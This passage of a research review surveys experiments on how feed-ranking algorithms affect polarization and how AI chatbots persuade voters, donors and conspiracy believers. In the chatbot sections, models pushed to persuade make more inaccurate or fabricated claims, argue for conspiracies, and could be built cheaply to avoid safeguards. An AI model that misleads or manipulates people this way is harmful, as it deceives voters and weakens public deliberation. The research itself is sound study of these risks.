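| Negative view of President Zelensky of Ukraine | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
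| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on raised the share of Republican-leaning priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It also raised the belief that the Trump investigations were unacceptable by 5.5 points and negative views of Zelensky by 7.4 points. An index of all the questions on policy and current events shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

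The 95% intervals around these estimates are wide, running from 0.7 to 8.7 points for priorities and from 1.8 to 13.0 for Zelensky. The positive results come from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample. The shift seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and Independents, but the sample is too small to establish this.

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, in a sample three times as large. Negative views of Zelensky fell by 0.8 points, and the published figures imply an interval from about −4 to +2. A full reversal of the 7.4-point rise lies well outside that interval. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization. The estimate for turning the algorithm on was −0.004 standard deviations.

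Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. For some participants, a browser extension saved the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 21.5% and 27.3%. The algorithmic feed also had more conservative posts (17.1%, against 14.6%) and slightly more liberal ones (33.0%, against 32.0%). People who turned the algorithm on then began to follow additional conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but not additional liberal ones.

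A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts its user follows, so accounts that people followed while using the algorithm still appear after they turn it off. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never turned it on. If a voter tries the algorithmic feed in June and follows three activists who oppose the identity card, she will still see their posts when she returns to the chronological feed in August.

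This would explain the Meta results, since people who had used Facebook for years already followed the accounts it had recommended. It might also explain why leaving a platform can have an effect when changing its ranking doesn't. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In a similar experiment in 2020, deactivation lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, although that result missed the researchers' preregistered threshold.

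The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556, and the 3.7-point rise in following any conservative account amounts to roughly ten people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and better educated than other users, and more of them used X for hard news. Reweighting the sample to remove these differences did not change the results, but some other trait, such as a taste for control, could lead people both to choose that feed and to react differently when they lose it. A better test would randomly assign newcomers to one feed or the other, switch half of each group later, and prevent some participants from following recommended accounts. If the asymmetry still appeared among people who could not follow those accounts, the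 explanation would be wrong.

The shift's conservative direction may not generalise. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggested that the algorithm promoted whatever drew engagement, which in that setting happened to be conservative content. The same ranking could favour the left elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

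### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between two feed tabs changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) isolated one of them, hostile political posts, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published a revised version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

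Their browser extension intercepted each participant's "For you" feed before it reached the screen. A large language model checked every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and biased judgment of politicised facts. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment altered their feeds.

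The study followed 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans for ten days in the summer of 2024, and their feeds were left unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added about eleven hostile posts a day that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

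The day after the study ended, participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the opposing party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Either result alone would be weak evidence, but two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. In surveys placed inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when participants saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more. These emotional effects had faded by the final survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

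In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues report no statistically significant change in engagement, measured by visits, reposts, likes and time spent, but the study was too small to rule one out. The repost rate among people who saw extra hostility was 1.07%, about double the 0.52% in their control group, yet even that difference was not significant. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile ones drew no more than moderate political ones, so engagement-based ranking could spread hostility simply by favouring political posts.

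### Five other ways to rank

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, for six months around the 2024 election. They selected three of their five rankings through a competition among researchers and chose the other two themselves:

- *Uprank Bridging* raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
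- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also lowered insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took positions that people don't expect of them.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted average Republicans and average Democrats would both find valuable.
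- *Add News* inserted stories on the user's own interests from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, until up to 15% of the feed was news.

The study had 9,386 participants, some of whom kept the platforms' ordinary ranking. Across all five alternative rankings together, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. All five estimates were reductions, but only two were statistically significant individually: *Add News* at 0.044 standard deviations and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* at 0.042. The study cannot establish that those two work better than the other three.

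This was one of ten preregistered outcomes and was significant only at the 5% level, so its agreement with Piccardi and colleagues' result makes it much more credible. The two figures measure slightly different things, since the earlier 2.1 degrees covered only feelings about the other party. Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5 degrees with two and a half years of the long-run rise in American affective polarization, which is about 0.6 degrees a year. A change of 1.5 degrees is still small on a 100-degree scale.

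The effect on engagement depended on the platform. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, for unknown reasons. The increase on X contradicts the common assumption that any departure from a company's own ranking reduces the time people spend on its platform.

Users' reported experience on the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* rankings. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team had too little chance to test the rankings on users beforehand, or that news about the other side is "kind of a downer". *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* is more promising because it lowered polarization without a significant decline in reported experience.

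### Limiting the loudest accounts on Bluesky

Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so researchers can test feeds there without altering a company's ranking from inside a browser. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues used this to compare three feeds over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or a "diversified extremity" feed that reduced the influence of extreme users who post a lot.

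Engagement-based ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), in Northwestern's business school magazine Kellogg Insight, reports that political posts alone increased by 57.3% after the election. Participants on the engagement-based feed also came to think their network was more hostile to the other party. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

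They also became worse at judging what other users would tolerate, but the university's two accounts differ on the direction of the error. Northwestern reported that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, while Kellogg Insight reported that they thought their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it was, perhaps because so many toxic posts had drawn angry replies. The second version is more plausible because Brady had expected heavy exposure to make extreme views look accepted, and both accounts describe the result as a surprise.

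The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. This result is more encouraging about the remedy than that of Stray and colleagues, who found that users' experience worsened. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and many of them had chosen it over larger networks, so they may dislike ordinary feeds more than most people do.

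### Why the results differ

The experiments look less contradictory once we compare what each one changed. Facebook's chronological feed changed several kinds of content at once. It showed people fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones, and effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the exposure they expected to cause hostility. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team similarly explains why its results differ from Meta's.

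A study's result also depends on which outcome it measures. Gauthier and colleagues found that opinions about Zelensky and the Trump investigations changed but feelings about Democrats and Republicans did not, so they would have reported a null result if they had asked only about parties. They suggest that feelings about parties are harder to change over a short period, though Piccardi and colleagues did change them in a week. An algorithm might push people towards different views on an issue without making them dislike each other more, and a feed full of insults might increase dislike without changing people's views.

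Platforms differ in how much political content they carry. About a third of the posts that Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw on X concerned politics or social issues, and the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained almost none. Someone who uses Facebook mainly for family photographs has less political content for a new ranking to move. Stray and colleagues changed each person's feeds on three platforms at once, so their polarization result cannot be broken down by platform.

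The evidence doesn't show that longer exposure produces larger effects. Ten days on X produced a change of about two degrees, six months on three platforms produced a change of one and a half, and three months on Facebook produced no detectable change. The studies differ in so many other ways that comparing them reveals little about the effect of duration. To learn whether an effect grows or wears off, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly while they used one ranking, and again after it ended.

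Together, the experiments support the claim that ranking can make people slightly more or less hostile to their opponents when it targets hostile material, and that on X in 2023 it moved some opinions in one political direction. They don't support the idea that feeds explain most of the polarization in a country like the United States, but they also can't rule out that feeds had a larger effect before researchers started measuring.

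### Hostility and knowledge

Affective polarization became the standard outcome partly because it is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of whether people understand a decision. Two voters may detest each other's parties and both know exactly what the identity card will cost, or they may get along well and share a false belief about it. It is also uncertain whether hostility harms democracy. Stray and colleagues found no change in support for partisan violence and acknowledge that other scholars see limited evidence that affective polarization leads people to support undemocratic behaviour.

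The few results on knowledge differ from the results on hostility. When Guess and colleagues removed reshares from Facebook, participants saw less from untrustworthy sources, but their knowledge of the news fell because reshares had also carried a lot of real news. Under *Add News*, polarization fell but news knowledge did not rise, so placing accurate information in a feed does not guarantee that people learn it. People may have scrolled past the added stories, or the stories may not have covered the topics in the survey.

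The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment that Jason Burton and colleagues designed to measure both accuracy and agreement. It took place in a controlled online setting rather than on a live platform. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted up, voted down or ignored 72 short argumentative posts on six topics. Then 1,000 others stated their beliefs on those topics, read a feed of three posts, and stated their beliefs again. The researchers randomly assigned which of five methods picked the posts in each feed.

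The baseline was random selection. One engagement ranking chose the posts with the most reactions of any kind, and a personalised version chose posts approved by the reader's own political side. Bridging-based ranking chose posts approved by both liberals and conservatives. Intelligence-based ranking chose posts that the researchers expected to make the group's judgment more accurate.

Personalized engagement ranking left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other method. Bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases, and intelligence-based ranking made factual judgments more accurate than random or engagement-based selection did. The university reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and reading three posts once is very different from scrolling for months.

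The experiment still separates two remedies that people often lump together. A bridging feed promotes posts that both sides like, but those posts may be wrong. An intelligence-based feed needs a way to tell which posts lead to accurate beliefs. Researchers can check that on questions with known answers, or on forecasts once the date has passed, but many political disputes offer neither. The jury theorem raises another concern, because a feed could make each person more accurate while leading everyone to make the same mistakes.

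Participants also rated the personalised engagement feed as more insightful, even though it had made their beliefs less accurate. A platform that judged the quality of users' beliefs by their satisfaction would therefore have kept the wrong ranking.

| Experiment | Feelings between parties | Knowledge or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, chronological feed | No detectable change | No detectable change in political knowledge |
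| Meta, no reshares | No detectable change | News knowledge fell |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | No detectable change | Not an outcome |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | Not an outcome |
| Stray and colleagues, five rankings pooled | Gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees | No detectable change in news knowledge |
| Brady and colleagues, engagement-based feed | People thought their network more hostile | Less accurate about what others find acceptable |
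| Burton and colleagues, personalised engagement feed | Beliefs on the topics moved furthest apart | Least accurate of the five methods |

None of these outcomes directly measures reasoning. Deliberative theorists care whether people have encountered the other side's main arguments and can answer them. At the end of a feed experiment, researchers could ask participants to write the best case for a policy they oppose. Judges could then score the answers without knowing which feed each person saw. If a bridging feed made people friendlier but no better at this task, it would have improved the tone of public debate but not its substance.

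### When everyone's feed changes

All of the field experiments assigned individuals to feeds and left the rest of the platform unchanged. If 5,000 people get a calmer feed, the minister promoting the identity card still writes for the millions who don't, as do newspapers and campaign groups. Any changes they have made to their writing to suit engagement-based ranking reach both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the two cannot detect those changes. Every experiment of this kind could therefore show no effect even if an algorithm had made a whole country's politics coarser.

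Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization by more than their experiment did. Politicians and journalists who wanted an audience would have a reason to write more constructively, and less polarized users would pass on less polarizing material to their friends. The browser extension also worked only on desktop computers, whereas people do most of their scrolling on phones. These expectations are reasonable, but none of the experiments has tested them, and producers may adapt in less welcome ways. For example, campaigns that once wrote to provoke replies could learn which phrases a classifier counts as compassion and add them to the same attacks.

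The larger objection concerns who decides which posts to lower. Piccardi and colleagues' classifier marks posts for "biased evaluation of politicized facts", a judgment on which parties often disagree. The tool also made users colder as readily as it made them warmer, and most of them noticed nothing. A company could use the same method to lower criticism of itself without most users noticing. Kellogg Insight presents the Bluesky feed as a way around this problem, because it limits the loudest accounts without judging content. However, Northwestern's description of the feed lists fewer toxic posts and more constructive dialogue among its aims.

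Letting users choose their own ranking would leave the company with less of this power. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will offer alternative feeds to people on Bluesky and related apps. It would show how such rankings work outside an experiment, on phones as well as computers. But people who pick a calmer feed probably already avoid political fights, and politicians will have little reason to change their posts for a small group of volunteers. To measure the full effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole regions on randomly chosen dates, and researchers would have to record what local politicians and newspapers published before and after.

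## Experiments on persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot can write an argument for a single reader and answer her objections, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts. To measure how well this works, researchers ask people for their opinion, randomly assign them to a persuasive conversation or a control group, and then ask again. Most of these studies record opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, so an effect of ten points means that the average answer moved ten points, not that one person in ten changed sides.

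### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of such experiments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, collaborated on it with several universities. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The smallest models could run on a laptop, and the largest included GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

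Talking with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that neither interactive nor personally targeted messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British result on interaction deserves more weight because its sample was very large. The two studies' results on targeting are similar.

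| What the researchers changed | Average gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training the model | 1.6 points |
| Further training to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 points (not significant) |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open models | 2.3 points |
| The same method, added to commercial models | 0.6 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
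| Information about the user | 0.4 points |

Among commercial models, size did not predict persuasiveness well, because each company also trains its models further in ways it does not disclose. Two versions of GPT-4o, which are probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues project a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from training a model with a hundred times as much computation as the best models then available.

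The method in the third row uses a model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to estimate how far a given reply will move the listener. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest estimate. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A group with little computing power could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot and avoid whatever safeguards the large companies impose. It would still need thousands of conversations with a record of how much each one changed somebody's mind. The AI Security Institute does not release its transcripts, partly because they could be used to train such a model.

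The small gain from personal information adds to the mixed evidence on personalisation. Researchers were already divided, according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, because targeting helps only if different groups respond differently to the same message, and some studies dispute that they do. A chatbot also learns about its listener during the conversation, so giving it personal information beforehand may add little.

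### Density and accuracy of claims

The researchers gave the chatbots eight persuasion strategies, and presenting facts and evidence worked best. Models told to do this moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences, both did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

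Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The size of this correlation is uncertain, but prompts and training methods that raised density usually raised persuasion too.

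The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also usually made them less accurate. A language model with web search, validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. Chatbots in those conditions made about 22 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. The number of false or misleading claims per conversation therefore rose from about one to between six and seven.

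David Rand, a senior author, suggests in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model pushed to make more claims runs out of true ones and starts to fabricate. Two results support this view that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to fabricate, its claims became less accurate but it did not become significantly more persuasive. When they trained open models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasion did not fall. Developers may therefore be able to require models to be much more accurate without making them much less persuasive, at least on issues with many true arguments.

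### Voters in real campaigns

In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on people with an upcoming election, whereas British adults discussing a policy had no imminent vote on it. They randomly matched each participant with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. They told it to be respectful, stick to facts and acknowledge the person's views. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

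| Vote | Participants | Approximate shift on the 0 to 100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, Harris voters 1.5 towards Trump |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | 10 points among opponents of the chatbot's candidate |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 2,118 | 10 points among opponents of the chatbot's candidate |
| Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs | 500 | More than 10 points |

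The American figures come from conversations about policy, as Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* puts the shift towards Trump at more than two points instead of 1.5. In both accounts, it was smaller than the shift towards Harris. Conversations about the candidates' personalities had less effect than those about policy.

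Rand told AFP that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, switched their voting intention (*Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). He added that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes.

The differences between countries may reflect how much voters already knew. By the autumn of 2024, most Americans had firm opinions about Donald Trump, but probably few people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics. Participants who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. If this explanation is right, chatbots sway voters least in presidential races and most in referendums, local elections and contests between unfamiliar candidates. Researchers could test this by measuring how much each voter knows about several questions on the same ballot, then using the same chatbot to try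 to persuade them on each question.

Facts again accounted for much of the persuasive effect, and a chatbot became far less persuasive when the researchers barred it from using them. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern, so it does not depend on an AI fact-checker's judgment. Rand thinks the models reproduce a difference in the online material they learned from. One party could therefore give its voters less accurate information than another party using the same model, even if both told it to be truthful.

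### Debaters, canvassers and the speed test

The persuasive effect of a chatbot means little without a human comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that make this comparison, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. Participants chatted by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI model. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders shifted participants' views on British policy questions by about 12.9 points.

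| Human persuaders | Effect against the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

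The researchers then invited the debaters back and had 43 of them study the AI that had beaten them. A coaching tool showed them how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. After about eight hours of coaching, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI models in that experiment still led them by 4.1 points.

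The AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write it, while the AI had averaged 294 words and answered almost instantly. The difference between the restricted models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

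When limited to human length and speed, the AI was about as persuasive as a very good debater. This is evidence against the idea that AI wins through some special insight into people's minds. Its lead came from how much it could say. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points each, about twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. They also rated the slower AI as more human.

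The test does not show which part of the restriction mattered, because length and speed changed together. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but nobody randomly assigned the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. More claims might persuade because each adds a little, because one of them is more likely to suit the listener, or because a long list looks like a strong case. An experiment could isolate the effect of the number of claims by varying it across messages of equal length, delivered at equal speed.

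Slow AI could still do harm. In the speed test, the restricted models still moved people nearly 10 points. Limits on message length would remove AI's advantage over a champion debater, but a campaign would still have something like a champion debater for every voter it could reach.

### Donations and other actions

The last of the four experiments measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI model or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the AI raised average donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI was more than three times as effective, although the ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.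 The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain.

The experiment shows that chatbots can change more than what people say in surveys. However, giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than setting up a monthly donation, and canvassers don't normally persuade people by typing alone. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, covered 14,779 British adults and eight causes. It found sizable effects on whether people signed real petitions with their names and email addresses.

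That earlier work also showed that a chatbot's effect on opinions does not predict its effect on actions. Conversations full of information change opinions most, but they were less effective at getting people to act. So for the donation experiment, the researchers told the AI to focus on what a single gift would achieve. Voting may be more like signing a petition than answering a survey, and none of the experiments described here measured actual votes.

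### From a conversation to an election result

A chatbot's effect on an election depends on its reach and on how long the change in opinion lasts. Suppose the identity card goes to a referendum in a country where 10 million people vote and opinion is evenly split. The Yes campaign offers a chatbot, and 2% of the 5 million No voters have a full conversation with it a month before the vote. The number of votes it wins is

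opponents × share reached × share who switch × share of the effect that remains

If one in ten switches, as in Canada and Poland, and a third of the effect remains after a month, as in the American experiment, the result is about 3,300 votes (5,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 1/3). Each switch takes a vote from No and adds one to Yes, so the gap changes by about 6,700 votes, or 0.07 percentage points.

| Case | No voters reached | Switch | Effect that remains | Votes switched | Change in the gap |
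|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot, a month before | 2% | 10% | one third | 3,300 | 0.07 points |
| The same, with the American switching rate | 2% | 4% | one third | 1,300 | 0.03 points |
| The same as the first, on the eve of the vote | 2% | 10% | all | 10,000 | 0.2 points |
| A widely used assistant that argues for Yes | 60% | 10% | one third | 100,000 | 2 points |

Wider reach helps the campaign much more than better persuasion. Doubling the switching rate doubles the votes won, while moving from a campaign's own chatbot to an assistant that most people already use multiplies them by thirty. The figure in the last row depends on users sitting through a political argument from a tool they had opened for another purpose, which is doubtful. Still, the owner of a popular assistant could reach many more people than a campaign that rents a model.

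If the No campaign has an equally good chatbot and reaches 2% of Yes voters, it wins back 3,300 votes and the gap does not change, although about 6,700 people have switched sides. If the Yes campaign reaches 6% of No voters and the No campaign reaches 2% of Yes voters, Yes gains 10,000 votes and loses 3,300, and the gap moves 0.13 points toward Yes.

Equal reach does not guarantee equal influence either, since the pro-Harris chatbot moved voters on the other side further than the pro-Trump one did. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that if both campaigns depend on the same few suppliers, those suppliers gain power by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A company that let its model defend the card but not attack it would make the contest one-sided again. Each participant in the election experiments talked to only one side's chatbot, so the experiments don't show what happens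 when a voter hears from both.

### How far the numbers carry outside a survey

Reach is the hardest number to estimate because researchers paid people to take part. The conversations in the debater study typically lasted 14 minutes, longer than many voters would choose to spend with a campaign's software. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them on an issue they cared about. It found penalties both for using AI and for openly trying to persuade. People who dislike such contact may never start the conversation.

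Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so a label may not protect people once they have started talking to a political chatbot. Public distaste for these chatbots therefore probably limits their reach more than their effect. Campaigns also have ways to start conversations. They already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to answer the replies. Canvassers would need about 23,000 hours to hold 14-minute conversations with the 100,000 No voters in the example, whereas software can hold many conversations at once.

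Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The pro-Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds and found no evidence that the chatbot persuaded people more. The two comparisons used different models and topics, and the second covered only three issues. A chatbot's advantage over a good advertisement is therefore much less certain than its advantage over a person typing. When a chatbot replaces an advertisement or a canvasser, AI's contribution is only the difference between their effects.

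The effects also fade. In the British experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the debater study's participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered the political questions again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

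The 1.9-point effect that remained is small, but it is evidence that participants had not only been telling researchers what they wanted to hear. It also suggests that a campaign would do best to talk to voters shortly before they vote, or repeatedly. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which matters most for assistants that people consult every day.

All these results come from text exchanges between strangers. A friend or a doctor has a standing with the reader that neither a debater nor a chatbot has. Voice and video might help human persuaders more than chatbots, although earlier studies found video only slightly more persuasive than text. The participants had also volunteered for online surveys, and people who never would may respond differently.

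### Moving people towards true beliefs

Chatbots can also persuade people out of false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* in *Science*. They asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted for at least two months. Such beliefs may persist because believers have rarely met anyone who could answer their specific evidence, rather than because, as many psychologists had thought, the beliefs meet needs that facts can't address.

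Rand, Pennycook and colleagues later found that the arguments still worked when people thought they came from a human expert, according to Waldron. The effect therefore does not depend on a special trust in machines, and a patient, well-prepared person might achieve it too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* applied the method to economic misconceptions. ChatGPT, instructed not to invent evidence, argued for the view that most academic economists hold. It persuaded people less when they had reason to think it politically biased. An opponent could exploit this by accusing an honest chatbot of bias, which takes far less effort than answering its arguments.

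Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues asked GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling it to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. Truth has no automatic advantage in these conversations, but false theories have fewer true facts to support them, so requiring accuracy makes them harder to argue for.

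### When persuasion by facts harms deliberation

If a voter who planned to vote No learns from a chatbot that the identity card would cut fraud, considers the point and changes her mind, she has done what deliberative theorists ask of citizens. The political scientist Ethan Porter, quoted by Scientific American, is encouraged by evidence that facts persuade people even when those facts conflict with their existing beliefs. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity or a residents' group argue against a wealthy opponent. If the only change were that voters heard more true and relevant facts, it would be hard to call the result manufactured consent.

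The chatbot's choice of facts complicates this. Suppose it gives her 37 accurate facts about fraud and convenience but never mentions that a similar database has leaked. Everything she has heard is true, but she still lacks the fact she most needs. Campaigners have always omitted inconvenient facts, but in public debate their opponents supply them. Argyle states in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the better argument can prevail only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Reporters can answer a misleading television advertisement because they have seen it, but they cannot do the same for thousands of private conversations they never see.

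The speed at which AI makes claims might itself do harm. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, which leaves little time to doubt any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether the AI was more persuasive than humans because it overwhelmed people's ability to argue back. If so, its effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders, because opinions formed with so little scrutiny usually fade quickly. Instead, the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect, which is indirect evidence against the idea that people were merely overwhelmed.

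False claims are the clearest harm, because listeners did not notice them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. Voters therefore cannot be relied on to filter out the errors, and accuracy depends on the companies that train the models and the campaigns that instruct them. Some models in the debater study were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so replacing human advocates with AI could make campaigns either more or less truthful.

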